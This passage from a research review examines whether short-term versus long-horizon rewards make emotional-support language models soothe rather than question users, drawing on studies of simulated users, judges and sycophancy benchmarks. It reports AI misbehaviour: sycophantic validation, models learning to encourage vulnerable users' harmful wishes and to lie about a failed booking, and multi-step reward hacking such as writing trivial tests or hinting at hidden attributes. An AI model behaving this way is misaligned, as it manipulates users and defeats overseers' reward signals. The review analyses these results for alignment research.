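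Two quantities determine whether to expect a difference, and a researcher could measure both before any training. Let $D_{\text{now}}$ be the number of points by which soothing beats asking straight away, and $D_{\text{later}}$ the number by which asking beats soothing over the rest of the conversation. Training on immediate change favours soothing if $D_{\text{now}}$ is positive. Training on the return favours asking if $D_{\text{later}}$ is larger than $D_{\text{now}}$. The hypothesis therefore needs

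$$0 < D_{\text{now}} < D_{\text{later}}$$

In the wedding example, sympathy is 17 points ahead after the first reply, and the question gains 37 points more after that, so the condition holds. But a good question can lift the user's mood at once, in which case the condition fails and both copies learn to ask. In the SAGE example where GPT-4o's reply raised the score by the full 10 points, the reply ended with a question. The condition also fails if asking never makes up for sympathy's early lead, perhaps because the policy doesn't use the answers. Both copies then learn to soothe.

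The reward also has to measure relief alone, which MICA's doesn't.

### Do longer conversations mean more patient support?

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they varied MICA's weight on later effects from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran five trials at each setting on EMPA's 30 test users.

| Weight on later effects | Cases passed (of 30) | Standard deviation across trials |
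|---|---|---|
| 0 (immediate part only) | 8.0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.71 |
| 1 (later-effects part only) | 8.4 | 0.55 |

The average number of cases passed provides little evidence about the effect of the horizon. The one-case gap between the first two rows is smaller than its standard error of about 1.2 cases. It is also smaller than the gap between the immediate-only result here and the 6.0 cases in MICA's separate comparison.

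The spread in results is more informative. It was more than three times as large with immediate credit alone as with the equal mixture. The paper doesn't make clear whether the spread is across five training runs per weight or five tests of one trained model. The first would mean that immediate credit trains less reliably, and the second that it produces a model that behaves less consistently.

The average conversation also grew from 26.9 to 32.3 turns as the weight on later effects rose from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the support became less short-sighted. They argue that immediate credit encourages replies that look good at the time but end the conversation too soon or unsettle the user, while good support often takes sustained effort. But longer conversations could also mean slower progress.

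EMPA's rules for ending a conversation help to separate these readings. A conversation can run for up to 45 turns, but it fails early if the user's state gets worse for five turns in a row. A longer failed conversation therefore means the model went longer before such a run, or avoided one altogether, which fits steadier support. A longer successful conversation means the user needed more replies, which fits slower progress. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds got longer, so both readings may be partly right. The number of successes hardly changed, which makes it less likely that successful conversations got longer because the model started to succeed with harder users.

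Neither reading shows whether the model asked more questions, because a model will take longer if it explores the problem before offering comfort or if it keeps repeating what the user said in kinder words. The policy had also trained on conversations of at most 15 turns, so roughly half of an average test conversation was past the training limit.

One EMPA measure comes closer to capturing the type of support. EMPA assigns each test user a main need (understanding, acceptance or a sense of agency) and scores how closely the replies match what the user needs at that moment, from −1 to 1. If immediate credit mainly taught comfort, the model trained only on immediate changes should fall furthest behind MICA with users who need understanding or agency. Zhang and colleagues report that MICA matched users' needs better on all three and don't single out any. This favours MICA in general but isn't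 evidence that the immediate-only model leaned towards comfort.

### What kinds of reply do the trained models give?

Huang and colleagues counted support strategies directly by labelling the trained models' replies in EMPA conversations. The ten labels included questioning, paraphrasing, validation, advice and reappraisal. Reappraisal is another name for reframing, so it counts here as mild challenge.

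MICA's policy mostly paraphrased, whatever emotion the user expressed. RLVER's policy used a wider range of responses, including paraphrasing, advice, validation and offers of help, and it adapted more to the user's emotion. Both rewards count later effects, since RLVER uses only the final score and MICA gives half its weight to the return, but this was evidently not enough to make questions prominent in either policy.

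It is a little surprising that advice is so prominent in RLVER's replies, because advice was rare in the strategy counts Wang and colleagues published for their PPO model with thinking. The two teams used different test users and labels, and may have tested different versions of the model, so strategy counts from separate studies are hard to compare even when they concern the same method.

Paraphrasing is also hard to classify. Repeating someone's problem in new words can check that one has understood it or simply express agreement, though CARE counts it as a form of understanding. In MICA's published conversation about parallel parking, the user remembers a driving instructor who told them they had no feel for the car. The model replies that this must have hurt, and that the user has now proved their ability. Later the user describes a music teacher who asked them to mouth the words in the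 school choir, and the model praises them for accepting themselves. It never asks a real question in twelve replies. This conversation shows that a policy trained with half the weight on later effects can still mostly affirm, but it can't show that MICA's models fail to explore when they should, because the user is celebrating and may not want questions.

Huang and colleagues replaced the MICA and RLVER rewards with CARE's rubric scores. After the change, MICA's replies contained more questions, reappraisal, information and encouragement to act. RLVER's replies contained more reappraisal but less advice and paraphrasing.

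The change to RLVER is the stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because the model challenged users more even though the horizon apparently became shorter. The content of the reward changed at the same time, so this doesn't mean that short horizons encourage challenge. But the new content outweighed any soothing effect of the shorter horizon.

The inequality above may explain this. If a rubric immediately scores a good question highly, $D_{\text{now}}$ may be zero or negative, in which case the question no longer depends on credit from later turns.

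Two earlier results also fit the view that horizon alone doesn't decide a model's style. RLVER's models without a thinking step gave stock reassurance, and RLFF-ESC's speed bonus can favour quick relief.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Outside emotional support, one experiment varied the timing of feedback, and its results favour the hypothesis. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise customers, for example on which product to buy. Raters judged the advice either immediately or after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product had a feature the customer needed. With immediate ratings, the assistants learned to give customers false hope, so satisfaction rose while the advice became less useful. Ratings made after the simulation led to more truthful and useful advice.

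This resembles a supporter who says whatever makes the person feel better now. Suppose a model tells the user in the wedding example that her friend will surely call to apologise. A rating given a simulated week later would penalise that if no call came. It would be less likely to penalise "You did nothing wrong," because the week's events may not contradict it. RLVER's final emotion score has the same weakness. The raters in *RLHS* had more information in the second version as well as rating later, and waiting helps when the consequences reveal new information.

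OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, points the same way. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. In addition, a thumbs-up measures approval, which may have little to do with whether a distressed person feels relieved.

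Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a general argument about cases like this in *Position*. People comparing two replies for training have to judge on the spot, so they tend to favour the one that seems more supportive. The training data doesn't record whether the user later regrets following that reply or makes progress with the problem. The model therefore learns to validate users and accept their view of events. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, in which training relies on plentiful immediate feedback because the outcome that matters comes late and is hard to measure.

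Anderson and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment that isolates the effect of the reward horizon. The argument's first step also need not hold, because people who compare replies can reward a good question if they expect it to help. CARE offers evidence on both sides. Training its rubric generator on people's choices between replies raised the early weight on validation, as Anderson and colleagues would predict, but the resulting policy asked more questions than MICA's.

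### Do ordinary chatbots soothe too much?

If training on preferences between single replies makes models soothe, ordinary chatbots should validate people more than other people do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure this. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image more than the situation warrants, which includes validating emotions without criticism and accepting a question's assumptions when it would be better to dispute them.

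One study compared eight models' answers with human answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models gave emotional validation in 76 percent of their answers, versus 22 percent for the humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90 percent, versus 60 percent. In one example, someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A person answered that the fear was healthy, while GPT-4o explained how to rebuild confidence.

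Cheng, Yu and colleagues also applied their measures to human preference datasets used in training, and found that these implicitly reward sycophantic behaviour. This supports the first half of the hypothesis, because it suggests that people favour comfort and agreement when they judge single replies. Testing the second half, that judgments based on later effects would favour comfort and agreement less, would require a comparison that these datasets don't contain.

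More recent chatbots still validate users a great deal. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four of them on 1,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. They ran the tests in April and May 2026 through both the consumer apps and the developer interfaces (APIs).

| Chatbot | Validates, API | Validates, app | Accepts framing, API | Accepts framing, app |
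|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4% | 89.3% | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 92.7% | 44.9% | 59.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% | 89.8% | 62.0% | 63.1% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 76 percent, because the posts describe conflicts in which other people thought the author was wrong. Nor are they evidence that validating someone prevents a model from challenging them. Through the API, Claude validated the author in 81.5 percent of replies but accepted their framing in only 44.9 percent, so at least 36.6 percent of its replies validated the author without accepting their framing.

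A high rate of validation in a chatbot is weak evidence about the reward that trained it, because the rate can also depend on how people reach the model. ChatGPT accepted the author's framing about 30 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and Claude and Gemini validated authors 11 to 15 points more often in the app. Consumer apps add their own instructions and other settings, but Klem and Peters couldn't identify which of these caused the differences.

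The percentages may be too high. Klem and Peters asked two people to label 100 replies. They found validation in 63 and 58 of the replies, while the language-model judge found it in 72. They found acceptance of the user's framing in 31 and 36, while the judge found it in 53. Agreement between the judge and either person was poor, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.34 across the three behaviours checked. Cheng, Yu and colleagues had reported much better agreement (at least 0.65), but their annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round.

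Agreement can harm the user in ways they don't notice at the time. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The user in the wedding example might therefore never call the friend. But the experiments concern unwarranted agreement, and Chi and colleagues found that a model can comfort someone without it.

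### Does more distress bring more comfort?

Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, studied how models' support changes during a conversation. They cut 469 Reddit posts by people seeking support into fragments averaging 23 words and sent these one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The user's messages were the same whatever the model replied. A language model labelled each reply with up to three of twelve kinds of support, and the researchers used each model's internal activations to estimate the level of distress it attributed to the user.

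In both models, teaching (giving facts, skills or explanations) became rarer as estimated distress rose. In Llama it fell from 35.8 percent of replies at the lowest distress level to 8.3 percent at the highest. Validation rose from 28.4 to 59.4 percent in Llama but stayed between about 60 and 67 percent in OLMo, which instead expressed more sympathy and gave less advice as distress rose. The teaching result is more reliable than the validation result, because two human annotators barely agreed on what counts as validation (kappa 0.16).

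In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend is pregnant says he has no idea what to buy or where to find parenting courses. Llama gives him some advice, starting with staying calm, and ends by telling him he will be an amazing dad. When Star and colleagues gave Llama the whole post at once, its answer covered parenting courses and financial planning. They worry that praise gradually displaces the practical help users ask for.

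This shows models becoming less instructive with people they take to be more distressed, but the study didn't vary how either model was trained, so it can't show that short-term rewards caused the change. The change isn't necessarily bad either, since a very upset person may not be ready for a lesson. None of the twelve labels covers questions, so they wouldn't reveal a drop in exploration. In Llama, situational appraisal, the label closest to reframing, varied by only 9 percentage points across levels of distress.

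### The missing experiment

The evidence from ordinary chatbots makes it believable that judgments of single replies favour comfort and agreement. *RLHS* adds that later feedback can correct this when the consequences expose a bad answer. Against the hypothesis, end-of-dialogue rewards have also produced very soothing models, and a reward for single replies has produced more questioning and reframing. These results are compatible if the horizon matters mainly when the reward measures mood alone. An experiment could find out by training four versions of the same model:

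| | Reward measures mood only | Reward measures understanding, acceptance and agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate change** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Undiscounted return** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions would use the same simulated users and judge. They would also compare each reply's credit with that of replies at the same turn, which MICA's sweep didn't do for immediate credit. If the hypothesis is right, version 1 will soothe more, and ask or challenge less, than version 3. If the content of the reward matters more than its horizon, the larger differences will be between the columns. If the horizon matters only when mood is rewarded, versions 2 and 4 will behave alike.

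A model that soothes well will soon face calmer users, who may need less soothing, and this can distort counts of its replies. The researchers should let each version hold its own conversations, but also give all four versions the same unfinished conversations and compare their next replies. Annotators who don't know which version wrote a reply could mark whether it soothes, asks a question to learn more, challenges the user's view, or endorses a claim it can't check. A reply can do several of these, so the main measure should be the share of replies that only soothe.

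Each version would need several training runs. If the share of purely soothing replies varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, five runs per version would give about an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the true difference between two versions is 10 points. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for their smaller models, the judge would take about 45 hours per run. Judging all 20 runs would take about 38 days on one machine with eight A100 processors, plus the time for generating replies and training.

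An easier first step would be to label the conversations from MICA's weight sweep. Its 55 trials with 30 test users each should have produced nearly 50,000 replies. If questions and reframing become more common as the weight on later effects rises, the longer conversations probably reflect more patient support. If only paraphrases become more common, slower progress is the better explanation for their length.

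## How far can a simulated future be trusted as a training target?

A simulated future becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, because each simulated message builds on the mistakes in earlier ones. Even a perfect simulation of one chat can't show whether the person is better off the following week. Rewarding a model for how the user feels later also rewards it for steering those feelings. A shorter horizon limits the accumulated error and the steering, but a judge then has to predict a reply's effects from the reply alone.

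### How do simulated help-seekers differ from real ones?

Simulated clients are mostly too easy to help. *PatientAct* (2026), which introduces a simulator of therapy clients, notes that clients in earlier simulators open up too readily, accept a new view of their problem without resistance, and resolve their main issue in one session. The experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) also found a simulated client too agreeable.

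*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared emotional language in 58 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, transcribed from online videos, with that in ten matched samples of sessions written by language models. After an emotional shift, the synthetic clients returned to their usual tone faster than the real clients in all ten comparisons. This is consistent with simulated users calming down too easily, but the measure only counts emotion words and includes returns from good moods as well as bad ones.

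The emotional courses of two synthetic clients' sessions were somewhat more alike (a correlation of 0.215) than those of two real clients' sessions (0.015), so a policy trained on synthetic clients may see too narrow a range of people. The correlation between real and synthetic sessions was also near zero (0.014), but this is weak evidence that the synthetic clients are unrealistic, because real sessions were just as unrelated to each other.

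Supporter models do worse when the simulated help-seeker is less cooperative. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) trained a help-seeker simulator on 8,868 support dialogues from Reddit, with adjustable levels of resistance, engagement and self-disclosure. They tested seven supporter models with it and with an older simulator that only prompts GPT-4o to act as a help-seeker. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the resulting dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings with the new simulator were 0.9 points lower for comforting and 1.6 points lower for suggestions than with the older one.

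In the worst dialogues, the supporters kept apologising to resistant users and kept questioning users who barely answered. A cooperative simulator would hide the excessive questioning by giving every question a useful answer, so it can overstate the value of exploring. A lenient simulator similarly overstates the value of reassurance. Heo and colleagues didn't compare their simulated users with real people turn by turn, so the size of either error is unknown.

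Simulated users also stay too long. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which role-played users rarely ended a conversation. *ESC-Judge* (2025) caps conversations at 20 turns because pairs of models keep thanking each other and saying goodbye. RLVER's simulated user leaves only if its score falls below 10, whereas a real person may close the app at a higher score for an unrelated reason, such as dinner being ready.

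A simulated user may drift from its assigned role without its self-reports showing it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), language models played students with ADHD. Their questionnaire answers about themselves stayed the same over nine turns, but observers saw the traits fade in unscripted conversations. If simulated help-seekers drift in the same way, one that starts out resistant could become agreeable while still describing itself as resistant.

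### How do small errors add up?

Suppose that, in the wedding example, a real user who gets questions instead of sympathy might leave after any turn, while a comforted user always stays. If the probability of staying is $p$ each time, the expected undiscounted return of the exploring conversation is

$$-2 + 7p + 20p^2 + 15p^3$$

| Probability of staying after each turn | Exploring | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
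| 100% (simulated user who never leaves) | 40.0 | 20 |
| 90% | 31.4 | 20 |
| 80% | 24.1 | 20 |
| 70% | 17.8 | 20 |

The simulator can predict every change in mood correctly and still rank the wrong opening first. The immediate reward for the question is −2 in every row, so this error affects only rewards that include later turns.

A 10 percent chance of leaving after each turn has the same effect on the expected return as a discount factor of 0.9. A 40-point gain is then worth 29 points if it arrives at turn 4, 15 at turn 10 and 2 at turn 30. People are presumably more likely to leave after some replies than others, and a support model needs to learn which replies drive them away. Lowering the discount factor to correct for a simulator that never leaves wouldn't teach it this, because the same discount applies after every reply.

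Errors in the simulated user's reactions also add up, and the damage comes from those that consistently favour one kind of reply. If the simulated user gains 2 points too many from every comforting reply, the immediate reward overstates the value of comforting by 2 points. A ten-turn return overstates it by 20 if the policy keeps comforting, which would cancel the question's whole lead in the original example. Random errors of the same size would add up to only about 6 points, because they partly offset each other. An error that is the same for every reply disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, as long as the conversations are equally long.

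Telling the simulator in advance how a conversation should go can make matters worse. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) analyses simulators that receive a label for the whole conversation, learned from conversations with an older policy. With a new policy, the same label implies different behaviour at each turn. The resulting error ratios multiply:

$$W_T = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T$$

If the ratios are independent with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the variance of their product is 1.6 after 10 turns and about 72 after 45. Heo and colleagues' simulator seems vulnerable to this problem, because its profiles include the length of the original conversation and how the person reacted in it.

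Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have long dealt with compounding errors by keeping simulations short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) starts each simulation from a situation that really occurred and runs it for only a few steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that shortening the simulation reduces the error in the reward, but that at zero length the policy is trained without regard to the future.

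RLFF-ESC does something similar when it starts partway through a dataset conversation and simulates the rest. RLVER and MICA simulate the whole conversation, so by turn 15 the simulated user may have been behaving unrealistically for several turns. Shortening the reward's horizon doesn't correct this, because even an immediate reward scores a reply to that unrealistic behavior.

### Do these errors reach the trained model?

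Flaws in a simulated user can cancel the entire improvement from training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained general-purpose assistants that differed only in the simulated user used for training. Each conversation lasted up to five turns and received one score at the end. An assistant trained with a role-playing model received higher scores from the judges in conversations with that model, but when 283 people tried the assistants, they preferred it to the untrained one only 51 percent of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58 percent of the time.

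The people in this study weren't looking for emotional support. On a separate benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Support is more like the open-ended tasks, since success depends on adapting to the person. Giving the role-playing model varied personas, as most support simulators do, closed part of the gap between it and the fine-tuned simulator, but using a larger role-playing model didn't help.

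*MIMESIS* (2026) also supports using simulators trained on human conversations. Agents trained with its 9-billion-parameter simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine other simulated users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulator kept scoring well with it while getting worse with GPT-4.1 as the user. Making the training simulator's replies more random prevented this. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is an easy way to catch overfitting, but it can miss overfitting to unrealistic behaviour that both simulators share.

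### What about the next week?

In the training studies, "long-term" means the end of one chat, which is at most eight turns in RLFF-ESC's evaluation and in EIBench, and 45 in MICA's tests. A reward with that horizon doesn't capture the harm of repeated reassurance. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, someone keeps asking about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. That reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation for weeks.

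A reward for lasting benefit would need a judge that can assess more than one conversation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *PRMB* whether existing reward models can do this for cognitive behavioural therapy. They made 13,893 test items from 118 six-session cases, which they collected from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and a synthetic dataset. Each item contains a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest messages.

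The reward model has to prefer the counsellor's original reply to subtly flawed replies written by language models. The flaws come from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. Half of the items have one flawed reply, and the other half have four. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs, and their majority vote agreed with the intended answer in 96 percent of them.

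| Judge | One flawed reply | Four flawed replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.0% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues take the drop between the columns as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models, but some drop is inevitable because the good reply has to beat four others. If the Llama model had an 86.5 percent chance of judging each comparison correctly and the comparisons were independent, it would get all four right only 56 percent of the time, so 67 percent is better than one might expect.

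The kinds of flaw the judges miss are more worrying for long-term rewards. With one flawed reply, the three best reward models and the three best general-purpose language models together averaged about 86 percent accuracy on misbehaviour by the therapist, such as not listening, and about 79 percent on negative effects of treatment. With four flawed replies, worsening problems and loss of hope were among the hardest to detect. But a longer history wasn't always an obstacle, as the Llama model's average accuracy rose from 75.8 percent in early sessions to 81.2 percent in late ones.

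PRMB tests whether a judge can use earlier context to evaluate a single reply. Each item counts the counsellor's actual reply as correct, whether or not the client later improved, so a reward model could get a perfect score without being able to predict which replies help a month later.

Researchers have to follow people after the conversation to find that out. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice doesn't improve their wellbeing. Evidence like this concerns the model's overall effect, so a trainer can't use it to decide which replies to credit.

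### Does a long horizon reward steering the user?

Suppose that at turn 2 the model tells the user in the wedding example that the friend was always selfish. The remark may not cheer them up immediately, but it could make all later sympathy more effective. The user might leave the chat feeling fine about losing a friend who drove three hours to their father's funeral. The return would credit the remark for all of that relief, while an immediate reward would credit it only for its immediate effect.

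Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of strategy multi-step reward hacking. It earns high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, and it needs at least two steps that wouldn't be enough separately. Their remedy is to credit each action only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate mustn't depend on seeing what actually happens next. The model can then learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

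In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. When the rewards were the same but no credit passed from the second step back to the first, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, an agent on a grid could block a camera to collect the same reward twice. It was more likely to learn this when its horizon was longer.

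In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that harmful steering can also appear without a long horizon. They trained models on simulated users' approval or disapproval. Some of these users asked about harmful things they wanted to do and approved of encouragement, and the models learned to encourage them. When only 2 percent of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving well with everyone else.

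| Experiment | Length | Does the problem depend on credit for later steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams: encouraging harmful wishes | 1 exchange | No |
| Williams: agreeing with extreme political views | 1 exchange | No |
| Williams: lying about a failed booking | 2 exchanges | Not necessarily, since the lie earns approval at once |
| Williams: nudging an undecided user towards a harmful act | 2 exchanges | Largely, since the act raises the user's later ratings |
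| MONA: trivial tests | 2 steps | Yes |
| MONA: blocked camera | Many steps | Yes |

The nudging experiment comes closest to steering a user's later state, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that its set-up is unrealistic because users who took the harmful action were usually pleased afterwards. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm. Training was unstable in those runs, so this result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

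MONA wouldn't have prevented the one-exchange cases, as Farquhar and colleagues say. A short horizon removes the model's incentive to prepare the user so it can earn rewards later, but not its incentive to flatter them now. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend the method for current systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most problems.

### Can a careful judge replace the simulated future?

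MONA relies on the judge, rather than the training algorithm, to account for a reply's later effects. If the judge doesn't predict that a question will help four turns later, the model won't learn to ask it, however much it would have helped.

Having a judge score each reply can still be worthwhile. The judge's mistake about one reply doesn't build on a simulator's earlier mistakes, and people can read the judge's reasons and object. But a judge that slightly overrates flattery does so at every turn, and training reinforces that error. CARE, the nearest example in emotional support, uses rubrics learned from people's comparisons of single replies.

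Better instructions may help the judge only a little. In PRMB's four-reply test, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 62.7 to 57.8 percent, while giving it relevant material about therapy raised it to 65.8.

Simulating the rest of the conversation to inform the judge can bring the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a loan task, where a model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on it. When approval for the rewrite depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the rewrite's tone. RLFF-ESC similarly credits single replies based on conversations that a frozen model completed. Crediting one reply at a time doesn't rule out the model learning to steer people, though it may not have done so.

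*RLHS* supports training on simulated futures, since feedback given after simulated consequences made its assistants more truthful. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight can reward multi-step strategies that people don't understand. Which view is right may depend on what the simulation reveals. An assistant's persuasiveness affects a distressed user's later mood but not whether a product has the promised feature, so hindsight is a less independent check in emotional support.

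### Which remedies help with which problem?

| Remedy | Accumulated simulator error | Benefit after the chat | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges | No | No | Only if some judges notice it |
| Shorter horizon | Reduces it | No | Reduces it across turns |
| Separate scores for relief, understanding and agency | No | No | Can expose it |
| Later checks with people | Reveal its effects | Measure it | Can expose it |

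Using several judges helps when their errors differ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges removes about 27 percent of the error variance, and adding more judges can't remove more than 40 percent. MICA gave similar results with three different judges. But every judge reads the same simulated conversation, so if the simulated user is unrealistic, the money is better spent on varying the simulator than on adding judges.

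A limited horizon works only if it is long enough to include the benefit. In the wedding example, sympathy leads by 20 points to 5 after two turns, but the question leads by 25 to 20 after three. If the simulator again adds 2 points for every comforting reply, sympathy leads by 26 to 25 after three turns, but the question still leads by 40 to 28 after four. So a longer simulation can give the right answer even though it contains more error. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise that counts the rewards over the next few steps and then adds an overseer's approval of the resulting situation.

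Scoring relief, understanding and agency separately makes it harder for relief to stand in for the other two. If a model's relief score rises during training while understanding and agency stay flat, the trainer can see that the model is mostly soothing. For evaluation, Chi and colleagues similarly recommend measuring specific behaviours alongside how users experience the support. A separate score for endorsing unverified claims would also be useful, since the remark about the selfish friend might score well on the other three. But if one simulator produces all the scores, a flaw in that simulator can make them all wrong.

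Only later checks with people can measure lasting benefit. The human comparisons of RLFF-ESC and CARE don't measure it, because the annotators judged single replies. Anderson and colleagues propose following up days or weeks later with users who opt in, using established questionnaires and questions about regret or progress. They would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

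Such a trial needs about 1,570 people per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in the models' effects on wellbeing, but only 63 per model if the difference is half a standard deviation. Even a large trial would only show which model helped more, not which replies deserved the credit. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a value model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, which could then be used to assign credit to each turn. Its predictions would have errors too, but a trainer could check them against what people later reported.
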